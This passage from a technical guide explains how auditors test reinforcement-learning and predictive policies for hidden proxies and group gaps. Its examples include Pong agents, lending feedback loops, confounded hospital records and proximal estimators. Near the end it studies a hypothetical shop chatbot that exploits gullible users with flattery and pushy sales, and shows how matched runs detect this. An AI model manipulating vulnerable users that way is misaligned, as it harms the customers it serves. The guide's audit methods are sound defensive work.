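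In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to look up its next move. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it or changing it at random. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency maps stayed nearly the same. The score affected the agent's play, but nobody could have told from the maps how or how much.

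Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but cannot confirm them. They tested their own method on agents without memory, and they expect its repeated interventions to work badly on recurrent agents, which can memorise.

A later case involves a proxy that nobody had noticed. In Pong, each player moves a paddle to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are more than 99% correlated. Saliency maps of trained agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agents played no better than random, although they could still observe the ball.

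An agent may also fail because a screen is unlike anything in its training, so this result alone does not prove that the agents tracked the opponent instead of the ball. Supporting evidence comes from another agent, which the researchers built to decide through readable rules. Its rules compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. After the researchers removed the opponent from its inputs and retrained it, the agent could play both versions of the game.

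People also draw the wrong conclusions from these maps. Towers and colleagues trained agents to pursue four different goals in Ms. Pacman, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
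| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

When participants were shown saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants were often overconfident, and their self-rated understanding of an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. They were recruited online, so trained auditors might do better. But the two best explanations both covered the agent's future behaviour, which a saliency map of one moment leaves out. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so even explaining every action might not make the overall strategy clear.

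*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, argues that tracking saliency throughout training makes it a more systematic tool. It cites earlier work in which agents' attention in Atari games gradually came to resemble where humans look, especially in agents that played better. Tracking saliency could help an auditor notice when an agent starts to respond to something new, but it is weaker evidence about why the agent responds, since the Pong agents' maps also looked sensible to humans.

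The underlying difficulty is that nobody knows a trained network's true mechanism, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) starts to address this by rebuilding the Atari console in a form that explanation methods can analyse. Every step of the console's working is known, so researchers can check whether a method explains it correctly. The paper shows this only for simple cases, such as how the joystick affects the screen, and a method that explains a console correctly may still fail on a neural network.

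### A lender whose decisions change its applicants

A policy can also produce a gap between groups without inferring anything about them. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a certain line, and half of each group starts above it. People who get a loan stay above the line in the next round with probability 0.9. Rejected people recover, meaning that they rise above the line, with probability 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B, perhaps because members of A have richer relatives. If p is the share of a group above the line and r is its recovery rate, the share in the next round is

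$$p' = 0.9\,p + r\,(1-p)$$

In the first round, the lender approves 50% of each group. In the second, it approves 65% of A and 55% of B. The shares settle at r/(r + 0.1), which is 80% for A and 67% for B.

An auditor who tests the first round finds no gap between groups. A gap appears in later rounds because of what happens to people after the lender rejects them. A paired test that changes only the group will never detect it, because two applicants with the same score get the same decision whatever their group. The score is also an accurate record of each person's position.

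Passing a fairness test in every round does not guarantee a good result. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) summarises work by Liu and others (2018), who showed that repeatedly enforcing fairness standards can halt a group's progress or widen the gap between groups. Sometimes the result is worse than if a lender had only maximised profit. Borrowers who default end up with lower credit scores, so approving more people can harm the group it was meant to help.

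### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, propose a way to work out how much of a long-run gap between groups comes from the policy. They measure how much each group's qualifications improve over time under the actual policy, then compare this with two hypothetical policies. The first refuses everyone a loan. Under the second, people move from round to round as they do under the actual policy, but each round's improvement is counted as if the lender had refused everyone in that round.

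- The direct policy effect is the gap in improvement under the actual policy minus the gap under the hybrid. It captures what the decisions do immediately.
- The indirect policy effect is the gap under the hybrid minus the gap under refusing everybody. It captures how earlier decisions changed the position people were in later.
- The spurious policy effect is the gap that would have arisen if the lender had refused everybody.

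To apply this to the lending example, we also need the probability that people above the line stay above it if the lender refuses them. Suppose it is 0.7 in both groups. After two rounds of decisions, the share above the line has risen by 22.5 percentage points in A and 8.5 in B, and the split is as follows.

| Part of the rise (percentage points) | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 23.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
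| Indirect | −7.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| Spurious | 6.5 | −7.5 | 14.0 |
| Total | 22.5 | 8.5 | 14.0 |

A loan raises the chance of staying above the line by 20 points for anyone who gets it. Both groups benefit equally in the first round, but in the second round more members of A are above the line and receive loans, so the direct effect favours A by 2 points. The indirect effect is negative because the first loans leave an extra 10% of each group above the line, where people can fall but can't gain by recovering. Members of A lose more from this because they were more likely to recover. The two effects cancel, so the gap would still have been 14 points if the lender had refused everyone.

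This result is a weak defence for the lender. "Spurious" means only that the gap exists under the baseline, and here the baseline includes the rejections from which members of B recover more slowly. The calculation does not show that the lender had no better policy. Jabbari and Wang prove, in a simplified model, that the long-run gap can vanish at low cost if the lender invests in people whose scores are likely to improve, even when their loans lose money at first. In a single round, by contrast, closing the gap can cost nearly all the lender's profit, even if the groups start out almost identical.

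Lear and Zhang also cite Hu and others' (2024) finding that a policy that ignores the sensitive attribute can hinder long-term fairness. In the lending example, suppose the lender can offer rejected applicants coaching that raises their recovery rate by 20 percentage points. If it coaches only members of B, both groups' approval rates settle at 80%. If it ignores group membership and coaches everyone, A settles at 86% and B at 80%, leaving a gap of 6 points. The law may forbid coaching only B, and an auditor who checks only whether the lender ignores group membership will prefer coaching everyone.

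In a loan simulator, Lear and Zhang trained policies with a penalty for the long-run gap and tracked the direct and indirect effects that make up the gap. The direct effect changed more during training, and they conclude that training reduces immediate effects more readily than delayed ones. If that holds generally, a developer who tries to fix a policy may be left with mostly delayed effects, which a one-round audit cannot detect.

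### A careers advert that reached more men

Real systems also operate among other people's decisions, which an auditor may not be able to observe. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries for careers in science and technology, targeted at both men and women. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was largest among people aged 25 to 44.

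The obvious explanations did not account for the advert reaching fewer women than men. Women clicked on it 0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131% for men, so an algorithm that optimised for clicks should have shown it to women more often. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap was not related to measures of women's education, employment and equality in each country, as it might have been if the algorithm had learned from local prejudice.

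Lambrecht and Tucker think the most likely cause was competition from other advertisers. Facebook auctions each opportunity to show an advert, and it suggested bidding about 5 cents more per click, on average, to reach women. The careers advert had the same maximum bid for everyone. For example, if rivals bid 15 cents to reach a man and 25 cents to reach a woman, a flat bid of 20 cents wins only the men. In separate data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men to add something to their basket, which would explain why advertisers pay more to reach them.

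The researchers call this evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive", because they could not observe the auctions or the algorithm. But if they are right, the hidden variable was how much shops selling household goods would pay to advertise, and it appeared in neither the advert's settings nor the algorithm's code. Someone reading the code would probably have found only an instruction to keep costs down. The gap could also change whenever rival advertisers changed their bids, so an audit might soon be out of date.

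The researchers also tried to balance the numbers by running an advert aimed at one gender, but Facebook rejected it under a policy meant to prevent discrimination in employment.

### What an auditor gains from a simulator

Developers usually train agents in simulators, which also gives auditors of policies advantages that auditors of predictive models often lack. An auditor with access to the simulator can set the hidden variable directly. Atrey and colleagues could move a wall of bricks and leave the rest of the game unchanged, whereas nobody can change a real customer's ethnicity and keep the rest of their life the same. In a simulated loan market, the auditor can change a borrower's group and can run a policy of refusing everybody, which no real lender would try.

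Simulated runs are also repeatable, because an Atari emulator given the same game, actions and random seed produces the same screens every time. Any difference between two runs therefore comes from what the auditor changed. A fast simulator also makes rare events easier to observe. One of the emulators that Maier and colleagues built runs about 3 million steps a second on a single graphics processor, not counting the agent's own computation. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million steps comes up about three times a second.

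Huang and Hooker had far less control when they examined car insurers using public quotes. An outside auditor in their position may not know all the variables that determine the price.

However, only a finished policy is repeatable. Lear and Zhang trained each policy several times and averaged the results because performance varied so much with the random seed. An auditor should therefore test the policy that the developer will use, not another one trained in the same way.

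More seriously, a simulator contains only the variables its builders included. If the lending simulator had given both groups of borrowers the same recovery rate, it would have shown no long-run gap. An advertising simulator without rival bidders would have omitted the reason the algorithm favoured men.

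## Auditing a policy from past records

Real records, unlike simulated ones, reflect the effects of every hidden variable, but they don't include the variables themselves. An auditor can still use the records to estimate how a policy would perform without running it, which matters in fields such as medicine, where trying out a bad policy would hurt people. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation because it uses records from one policy (the doctors', say) to evaluate another. Repeating the estimate for each group of patients also shows the gap in outcomes that the new policy would cause between groups.

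### Reweighting the records

The standard method is importance weighting. It gives a recorded trajectory more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to take the same actions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, write the value of the new policy as

$$E\left[\,Y \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(A_t \mid H_t)}{\pi_b(A_t \mid H_t)}\right]$$

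Here Y is the total reward of a trajectory with T decisions, A is the action at each step, and H is everything recorded before that action. The old policy is π_b and the new one is π_e. If doctors treated half their patients at random and the new policy treats everyone, each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each untreated patient gets a weight of 0.

The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, so their variance can grow exponentially. Suppose doctors chose between two drugs by coin flip at each of 10 decisions, and the new policy always picks the first drug. On average, only one record in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout, and it gets a weight of 1,024. With 10,000 records, the estimate depends on about ten patients. With 20 decisions, the auditor would need about a million records to expect a single match.

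A new policy that resembles the old one is easier to evaluate. If the new policy picks the first drug 60% of the time, the average squared weight is 1.04 for one decision and 7.1 after 50 decisions. The 10,000 records give an estimate about as precise as 1,400 records collected under the new policy would.

The method also assumes that the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one would take. Its second assumption is that there are no hidden confounders, meaning that the records contain everything that both guided the original decisions and affected the outcomes. Namkoong and colleagues observe that researchers often leave this second assumption unstated, although it almost always fails when nobody knows exactly how the old decisions were made.

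### When nobody recorded severity

Suppose a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild patients, and its records omit severity.

| | Treated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe patients | 90 | 50% | 30% |
| 100 mild patients | 10 | 95% | 90% |

Treatment helps both groups, and treating everyone instead of no one would raise survival by 12.5 percentage points, from 60% to 72.5%. But most of the treated patients in the records are severe cases. On average, 54.5 of the 100 treated patients survive (45 severe and 9.5 mild), compared with 84 of the 100 untreated patients, so treatment appears to lower survival by 29.5 points.

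Importance weighting repeats the error. As far as the records show, each patient had a 50% chance of treatment, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimate for treating everyone is 54.5%. If the records included severity, a treated severe patient would get a weight of 1/0.9 and a treated mild patient 1/0.1. The estimate would then be (45/0.9 + 9.5/0.1)/200 = 72.5%, which is correct. With records for a million patients but no data on severity, the estimate would be more precise but still wrong.

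The correct weights depend on the probability of each decision, so the auditor doesn't need severity if the records include that probability. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) cites a proof of this by Chandak and colleagues, which covers very general kinds of confounding. Doctors don't record these probabilities, but software can, and a developer who logs the probability of every action makes later audits much easier.

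*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) shows that the error has no upper limit, with an example in which importance weighting overestimates a nearly worthless policy by an amount that grows with the size of the rewards. The paper also simulates a clinic where the doctor's mood and impression of the patient influenced both the treatment and the reward. Once this influence exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, importance weighting wrongly ranked a new policy above the doctor's, even with ten million trajectories. The estimate stayed accurate despite the confounding in another version of the clinic, but the researchers had to search for that version.

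### Bounds on the effect of a hidden confounder

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounder with a limit on its strength. In a widely used version by Tan, e(x) is the probability of treatment for patients with records x, and e(x, u) is the true probability once the hidden variable u is also known. The model assumes that the odds differ by at most a factor Λ:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))} \le \Lambda$$

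If Λ is 1, hidden variables had no influence on treatment. In the hospital example, the recorded odds are 1, so at Λ = 2 the true odds lie between 1/2 and 2. The true probability of treatment is then between 1/3 and 2/3, and every patient's weight is between 1.5 and 3.

The auditor next looks for the weights that make treatment look best. Treated patients who survived get a weight of 3 and those who died get 1.5, so survival with treatment is 163.5/(163.5 + 68.25) = 70.5%. Untreated patients who survived get 1.5 and those who died get 3, so survival without treatment is 126/(126 + 48) = 72.4%. Treatment appears to lower survival by 1.9 points even in this best case, and by 54 points in the worst case, so an auditor who chose Λ = 2 would conclude that treatment causes deaths.

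These bounds are looser than they need to be. The treated patients represent all 200 patients, so their weights should add up to 200, but in the best case they add up to 232. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) refines the method, and the bounds below keep the total at 200.

| Λ | Effect of treating everyone (percentage points) |
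|---|---|
| 1 | −29.5 |
| 2 | −47.1 to −10.1 |
| 2.84 | −52.4 to 0 |
| 4.1 | −56.2 to +12.5 |
| 9 | −60.8 to +28.1 |
| No limit | −64.8 to +35.3 |

At Λ = 2, the sharper bounds make the false conclusion look more secure, because the interval's upper end is −10.1 instead of −1.9. The interval includes the true value only when Λ is at least about 4.1. The real factor is 9, because 90 severe patients received treatment for every 10 who did not. At Λ = 9, the auditor can't tell whether treatment helps or harms, and the interval is only slightly narrower than the one with no limit on confounding.

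### Defending a choice of Λ

*A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (2023) notes that a plausible range for the parameter is hard to define, which is a weakness of this approach. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by reporting the value at which the conclusion fails, here 2.84. Readers can then judge whether doctors' unrecorded knowledge could have changed the odds of treatment that much.

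*Sensitivity to Unobserved Confounding in Studies with Factor-structured Outcomes* (2022) suggests judging a value of Λ by measuring how much the odds of treatment change when a known variable is added to the model that predicts treatment. Suppose the doctors treated 60% of older patients and 40% of younger ones. Adding age to the model then changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. If no other recorded variable changes them more, a Λ of 2 seems more than large enough.

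That reasoning fails badly in the hospital example because the doctors relied mainly on severity, which nobody recorded. A better check is to have clinicians rate severity from a sample of full patient charts, without telling them who survived. With 20 charts each from treated and untreated patients, they should find about 18 severe patients among the treated and 2 among the untreated. Since the two groups are the same size, the odds of treatment for severe patients are about 9 to 1. A sample of 40 is small, but it's enough to rule out a factor of 2.

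Auditors should also check which parameter a study uses. Rosenbaum's older model uses Γ to limit how much the odds of treatment can differ between two patients with identical records. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) shows that a limit of Λ implies a limit of Γ = Λ². In the hospital, the odds are 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild ones, so Γ is 81. A finding that holds up to Γ = 4 is less robust than it may sound, because that limit corresponds to Λ = 2.

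The bounds are much wider for sequences of decisions. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) presents a version of Tan's model with a separate Λ for each decision. Even if every Λ is only 1.1 and the recorded odds are 1:1, the largest possible weight for a trajectory of 50 decisions is 117 times the smallest (1.1⁵⁰). Namkoong and colleagues conclude that when hidden confounders can affect every decision, almost any off-policy estimate is open to question.

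They therefore study cases where the confounder affects only one decision. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure can delay the first dose of antibiotics. They assume that the care team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis care and of treatment for autistic children, limiting the confounding to one decision gave bounds narrow enough to be useful. The bounds are narrow mostly because of this assumption. If nurses keep reacting to how ill a patient looks, the confounding continues and the bounds are too narrow.

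### Recovering the value from two proxies

Proximal methods can recover the policy's actual value despite a strong confounder if the records contain two suitable proxies for that confounder. Suppose the hospital records a flag from the nurse who first saw the patient, and a blood test whose result arrives after the doctor has decided on treatment. Each is positive for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and among patients of equal severity the two are unrelated. On average, the 100 treated patients divide as follows.

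| Treated patients | Test positive | Test negative | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 58 | 16 | 37.9 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 10 | 16.6 |

The auditor looks for one score for a positive test and another for a negative test that together reproduce the number of survivors in both rows:

$$58h_1 + 16h_0 = 37.9, \qquad 16h_1 + 10h_0 = 16.6$$

The solution is h₁ = 0.35 and h₀ = 1.10. Half of the 200 patients test positive, so the average score is 0.725, which is the survival rate if doctors treated everyone. The same calculation for untreated patients gives scores of 0.10 and 1.10, which average 0.60. The difference of 12.5 percentage points is the true effect, even though severity was never recorded.

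The scores work because they average to the right survival rate at each severity. The average is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 50% for severe patients and 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 1.10 = 95% for mild patients. The individual scores are not survival probabilities, since one of them exceeds 1. The two rows mix severe and mild patients in different proportions, so only scores that average correctly for both kinds of patient can fit both rows. Researchers call the rule that assigns these scores a bridge function.

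Bennett and Kallus extend this calculation to sequences by nesting one such problem inside another, one for each decision. In terms of the hospital, their conditions are:

1. Among patients of equal severity, the flag is unrelated to the blood test and to how patients would fare with or without treatment.
2. Among patients of equal severity, the doctor's decision is also unrelated to both of these. The decision can't depend on the test result, the treatment can't change it, and no second confounder can exist.
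3. The proxies are informative enough. In the simplest case, each needs at least as many possible values as the hidden variable, and must distinguish between all of that variable's values.
4. Doctors sometimes treat and sometimes don't treat patients of each severity.

The first condition would fail if flagged patients also got beds on a better ward, and the second if doctors received the test result before deciding. The auditor can't fully verify either condition from the records, because both concern patients of equal severity. If the third condition nearly fails, the two equations become almost the same, and small sampling errors greatly change the answer. Tennenholtz and colleagues saw this in one of their simulated clinics, where proxy-based estimates became erratic.

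Proxies may be easier to find in records that follow a patient over time, because earlier and current measurements can both stand in for the same hidden state. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that this fails if the hidden state changes completely at random between steps, because earlier measurements then contain no information about the current state. Using an earlier measurement as a proxy also restricts which policies the auditor can evaluate. In the simplest version, the new policy may use only the current measurement.

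Bennett and Kallus note that the first proxy can also be information that the records contain but the policy may not use, such as a sensitive characteristic. This option suits audits particularly well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) extend proximal methods to actions such as doses. They suggest using either the choice of hospital or information that arrives after treatment as the second proxy. The choice of hospital is risky because hospitals may differ in how readily they treat the same patient, which would violate the second condition.

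### A simulated test on sepsis

Bennett and Kallus tested their method on a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate the right answer. At each of three steps, a policy decides whether to give a patient antibiotics, a ventilator, and drugs that raise blood pressure. The hidden variable is diabetes. The records list a random quarter of patients as "not diabetic" whether or not they have diabetes, but the simulated doctors always know which patients have it.

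A new policy was trained on 10,000 of these records as if they were complete. Its true value was −2.275, worse than the doctors' −1.799. Its value was then estimated from each of 50 fresh sets of 10,000 records.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Correctly ranked the new policy below the doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores confounding | −1.261 | 0.054 | 0% |
| Proximal, best single setting | −2.370 | 0.597 | 82% |
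| Proximal, automatic setting | −2.459 | 0.182 | 100% |

The method that ignores confounding was wrong every time, but its estimates varied the least, so an auditor who judged the methods by their error bars would have chosen it.

Choosing the best single setting required knowing the true answer, so nobody could do it in a real audit. The automatic procedure, which does not need the true answer, runs the method with 81 settings, discards estimates outside the range of observed rewards and takes the median of the rest. Bennett and Kallus developed this rule after noticing in an earlier experiment that bad settings usually give absurd values.

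The simulator has 2,880 true states but only 1,440 possible observations, so it does not meet the simplest version of the third condition. The method still ranked the policies correctly, which suggests it can tolerate some violation of that condition. Longer trajectories are a greater concern. Bennett and Kallus expect the variance to grow roughly with the square of the number of decisions if the problem stays well behaved. But their estimator, like importance weighting, multiplies one factor per decision, so an auditor shouldn't count on growth that slow over dozens of decisions.

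### Training on confounded records

Developers face the same problem when they use records to train a policy rather than evaluate one. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model of how the environment responds and then plans with it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses a proximal method to correct the rewards in such a model, but leaves the predicted next state as an average over the hidden variable, weighted by how common each of its values was among people who received that action. In the hospital example, the model would predict survival correctly but could still predict that treatment raises a patient's fever, because most treated patients were severely ill. An auditor should check the model's predictions of later states separately from its rewards.

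*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) adds worst-case bounds to deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. The agent learns in the usual way about the action that the recorded player took. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next state.

One test used 12 Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the agent. In Pong, the agent could not see the opponent, but the expert player who produced the records could. The expert aimed for the centre mainly when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better in the records than they are. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the new agent averaged 1.04 across the games. Standard deep Q-learning scored 0.10 with the same kind of records.

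These results are impressive, but the researchers hid parts of the screen that they thought a player could win without. The method does worse in the hospital example. In the worst case, every patient would have died under the option they did not get, so treating everyone would save 27% (half of 54.5%) and treating nobody would save 42% (half of 84%). A learner that maximises worst-case survival would therefore withhold treatment. Its guarantee of 42% would hold, since 60% survive without treatment, but treating everyone would save more.

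### Imitators that copy a correlate

Some policies learn by predicting what an expert did, without any reward. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described a typical failure in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Suppose a light on a car's dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Drivers brake for several seconds at a time, so in recordings the light predicts braking at the next moment almost perfectly. An imitator can learn to ignore the road and brake when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start braking.

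An auditor who tests this imitator on more recordings will find that it predicts the driver's actions very well, because the light is just as informative in those recordings. Removing the light from its inputs would make it drive better, even though its predictions would get worse. The problem here is an extra input, whereas the usual problem with hidden variables is a missing one.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies imitators that also lack something the expert knew. The expert acts on a patient's recorded state and a hidden state, but the imitator receives at most a noisy measurement of the hidden one. The imitator can fail if it uses this measurement and another hospital calibrates its equipment differently, or if it ignores the measurement and the relationship between the recorded and hidden states changes.

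Their alternative is to choose the action that the expert would take most often in a given recorded state if the hidden state varied as it does in the whole population. This averages over the hidden state with the same weights for everybody, as in the discrimination-free insurance price. They calculate the average with a two-proxy method like the one above, using the patient's previous recorded state and the noisy measurement as proxies.

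Bo and Ghassami tested the method on hourly vital signs from real intensive-care patients, with blood lactate level as the hidden state. The data did not include doctors' actions, so they simulated them with a rule. Their imitator's error stayed stable when the patients or the measurements changed, while ordinary imitators' errors rose.

This stability can make the imitator much less accurate. Suppose doctors treat exactly the severe patients, who make up 45% of all patients but 80% of those with low blood pressure. The new imitator would treat nobody, because most patients are mild. An ordinary imitator would treat patients with low blood pressure and agree with the doctors on 80% of them. Bo and Ghassami accept that ordinary imitation is often sensible when nothing changes between training and use, so an auditor needs to find out how likely a change is.

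### Choosing between an estimate, bounds and no conclusion

The methods in this section need different evidence, so an auditor can choose among them by checking what the records contain:

1. Find out how the old policy chose its actions. If software logged the true probability of each action, importance weighting with those probabilities gives a valid point estimate despite hidden confounders. If people made the decisions, ask them what they considered that the records leave out.
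2. Check how many trajectories determine the estimate. If a handful carry nearly all the weight, or the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions, the records can't support a useful point estimate. The auditor may still be able to evaluate a policy closer to the old one, or a shorter sequence of decisions.
3. If the records seem to cover everything important, report a point estimate together with the value of Λ at which the conclusion would fail.
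4. If something important is missing, look for two proxies and write down why each condition should hold before calculating anything. Report the result as a point estimate only if it changes little across reasonable settings. If two different pairs of proxies disagree by more than chance allows, at least one pair probably violates the conditions.
5. Without usable proxies, calculate bounds for a range of Λ based on evidence such as a chart review. Draw a conclusion only if it holds across the whole range.

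In the hospital example without the flag and the blood test, the auditor reaches the last step. The apparent harm is no longer certain once Λ reaches 2.84, and the chart review suggests that Λ is near 9. The auditor should therefore decline to say whether treatment helps, even though the records show a gap of 29.5 points. The hospital could find out by starting to record severity or by running an experiment.

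## Auditing a policy by experiment

An auditor who can run the policy can set a hidden variable and compare the results, rather than reconstruct its effect from old records. With a simulator, the auditor first predicts which variables could matter, then changes one of them in matched runs, reads and alters the agent's memory, and tests whether the agent gains by changing its environment. When no good simulator exists, the auditor can experiment on the live system with constructed accounts or paired adverts.

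### Step one: predict which variables matter

A policy could respond to anything its observations reveal, so the auditor first works out which variables would help it earn reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a node for each variable, for the decision and for the reward, and an arrow wherever one node directly affects another. An arrow from a variable into the decision means the agent observes that variable.

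In their main example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. The model receives each applicant's gender and high school, but not race. The diagram has these arrows:

- Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that quality affects their university grade.
- High school and gender each have an arrow into the predicted grade, because the model observes both.
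- The predicted grade and the true grade together determine accuracy.

A policy responds to a variable if, with every chance event held fixed, changing the variable would change the decision in at least one case. If every optimal policy responds to it, the variable has a response incentive. To test whether a diagram allows a response incentive, Everitt and colleagues first look for observations that add no information about reward beyond the agent's other observations, and delete the arrow from each of these to the decision. They then check whether a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision.

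Gender has no response incentive, even though the model receives it, because gender has no effect on grades in this imaginary cohort and its arrow into the prediction disappears. The model never receives race, but race can still have a response incentive because the path from race through high school to the prediction remains. The diagram contains no numbers, so it shows only that this incentive is possible. If every school taught equally well, an accurate model would not need to treat students from different schools differently.

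A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute, and everything that attribute affects, been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that an attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. More training would therefore not stop the grade model from depending on race, because the most accurate model also depends on race.

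If the university removes high school from the model's inputs, the response incentive disappears. But race then gains "value of information", meaning that the model could predict better with race as an input. A new input that reveals race, such as a home address, could bring the dependence back, so the auditor should redraw the diagram whenever the inputs change.

Response incentives can miss a proxy because they depend on causal effects, not correlations. Suppose country of birth affects both a customer's religion and where they live, but religion has no effect on where they live. Changing a customer's religion would leave their postcode and insurance price unchanged, so religion has no response incentive, even though the postcode is a proxy for it. An auditor looking for proxies should add such common causes to the diagram and check for them separately.

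Trained policies can also depart from what an optimal policy would do. In *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, Karine, Klasnja and colleagues simulated agents that decide when to send people health messages. Some agents received the probability of each possible context, and others received only the most likely context. The most likely context can be worked out from the probabilities, so an optimal policy would do at least as well with the probabilities. When the most likely context was wrong 18% of the time, the probabilities raised the average total reward of agents trained with one algorithm from 1,784 to 2,577. When it was wrong 41% of the time, they lowered the average total reward of agents trained with another algorithm from 1,264 to 1,190, a statistically significant fall over ten repetitions. The diagram therefore lists the variables a trained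 policy might respond to, and the auditor has to run experiments to find out which ones it does respond to.

The graphical test covers only one agent making one decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes extending it with diagrams of several agents and decisions. For now, the auditor can analyse one decision at a time, holding the agent's later choices fixed. In the chatbot example, a user's gullibility affects both the messages the chatbot observes and the reward for flattery, so gullibility belongs on the list.

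### Step two: change the variable in matched runs

Suppose a shop's chatbot holds 20-turn conversations with simulated users, and an auditor wants to know whether it exploits gullible ones. Gullible users might spend more even if the chatbot treated everyone alike, so comparing their spending with that of ordinary users would not answer the question. The auditor therefore varies two things separately, whether the user's messages sound gullible and whether the user reacts gullibly to the chatbot's answers, and runs all four combinations.

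| Average spending per conversation | User reacts as ordinary | User reacts as gullible |
|---|---|---|
| Messages contain ordinary cues | 20 | 26 |
| Messages contain gullible cues | 21 | 35 |

Changing both the users' reactions and the cues in their messages raises spending by 15. Changing only the reactions raises it by 6. The other 9 appears only when the chatbot also receives the gullible cues, so it comes from how the chatbot treats those users. This split is approximate, because the chatbot may also infer gullibility from reactions such as a quick purchase. In that case, part of the 6 also comes from how it treats them.

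The auditor repeats this with 400 random seeds, which makes 1,600 conversations. A seed fixes every chance event in the simulator, such as the user's budget, the product they want and whether the payment page fails. All four versions share it, so the auditor can subtract one from another within each seed. If spending has a standard deviation of 30 in each version and a correlation of 0.8 between matched versions, the standard deviation of the difference is

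$$\sqrt{30^2 + 30^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 30^2} \approx 19$$

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the cues is then 9 ± 1.96 × 19/√400, or about 7.1 to 10.9. With unrelated seeds, the interval would be 4.8 to 13.2, and matching the precision of the paired design would take 2,000 conversations per version instead of 400.

The auditor needs about 7.84σ²/Δ² pairs to detect a difference Δ with 80% probability at the 5% level, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired difference, estimated from a small pilot. If σ is about 19, detecting a difference of 3 takes about 314 pairs. Each pair counts as one observation, however long the conversations are, because the 20 turns of one conversation are not independent. Detecting rare behaviour takes more runs. If none of 400 conversations contains a certain kind of lie, its true rate could still be about 0.75%.

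Matching fails if all chance events draw on one stream of random numbers, because once one run uses an extra number, every later event in that run draws a different number from its counterpart in the other run. The auditor can avoid this by giving each kind of event its own stream, with a number reserved for each turn. The auditor should run two checks before the real comparison. Two runs set up identically should produce identical conversations, and if they don't, the auditor has to measure the remaining randomness. Changing something that should not matter, such as the user's favourite colour, should produce an average difference near zero.

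Matched conversations soon diverge, so the auditor should compare the outcomes of whole conversations rather than single turns. These outcomes include total spending, the number of pushy answers and whether the user got what they came for.

### Delivering cues in sequence

A policy with memory may react to the order and spacing of cues as well as their number. Suppose an agent remembers a suspicion score that halves each turn, then rises by 1 if the latest message contains a cue. The agent becomes pushy when the score reaches 1.4.

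- Cues in two consecutive messages take the score to 1 and then 1.5, so the agent turns pushy.
- With one ordinary message between the cues, the score goes from 1 to 0.5 to 1.25, and the agent stays polite.
- With both cues in a single message, the score reaches only 1, and the agent again stays polite.

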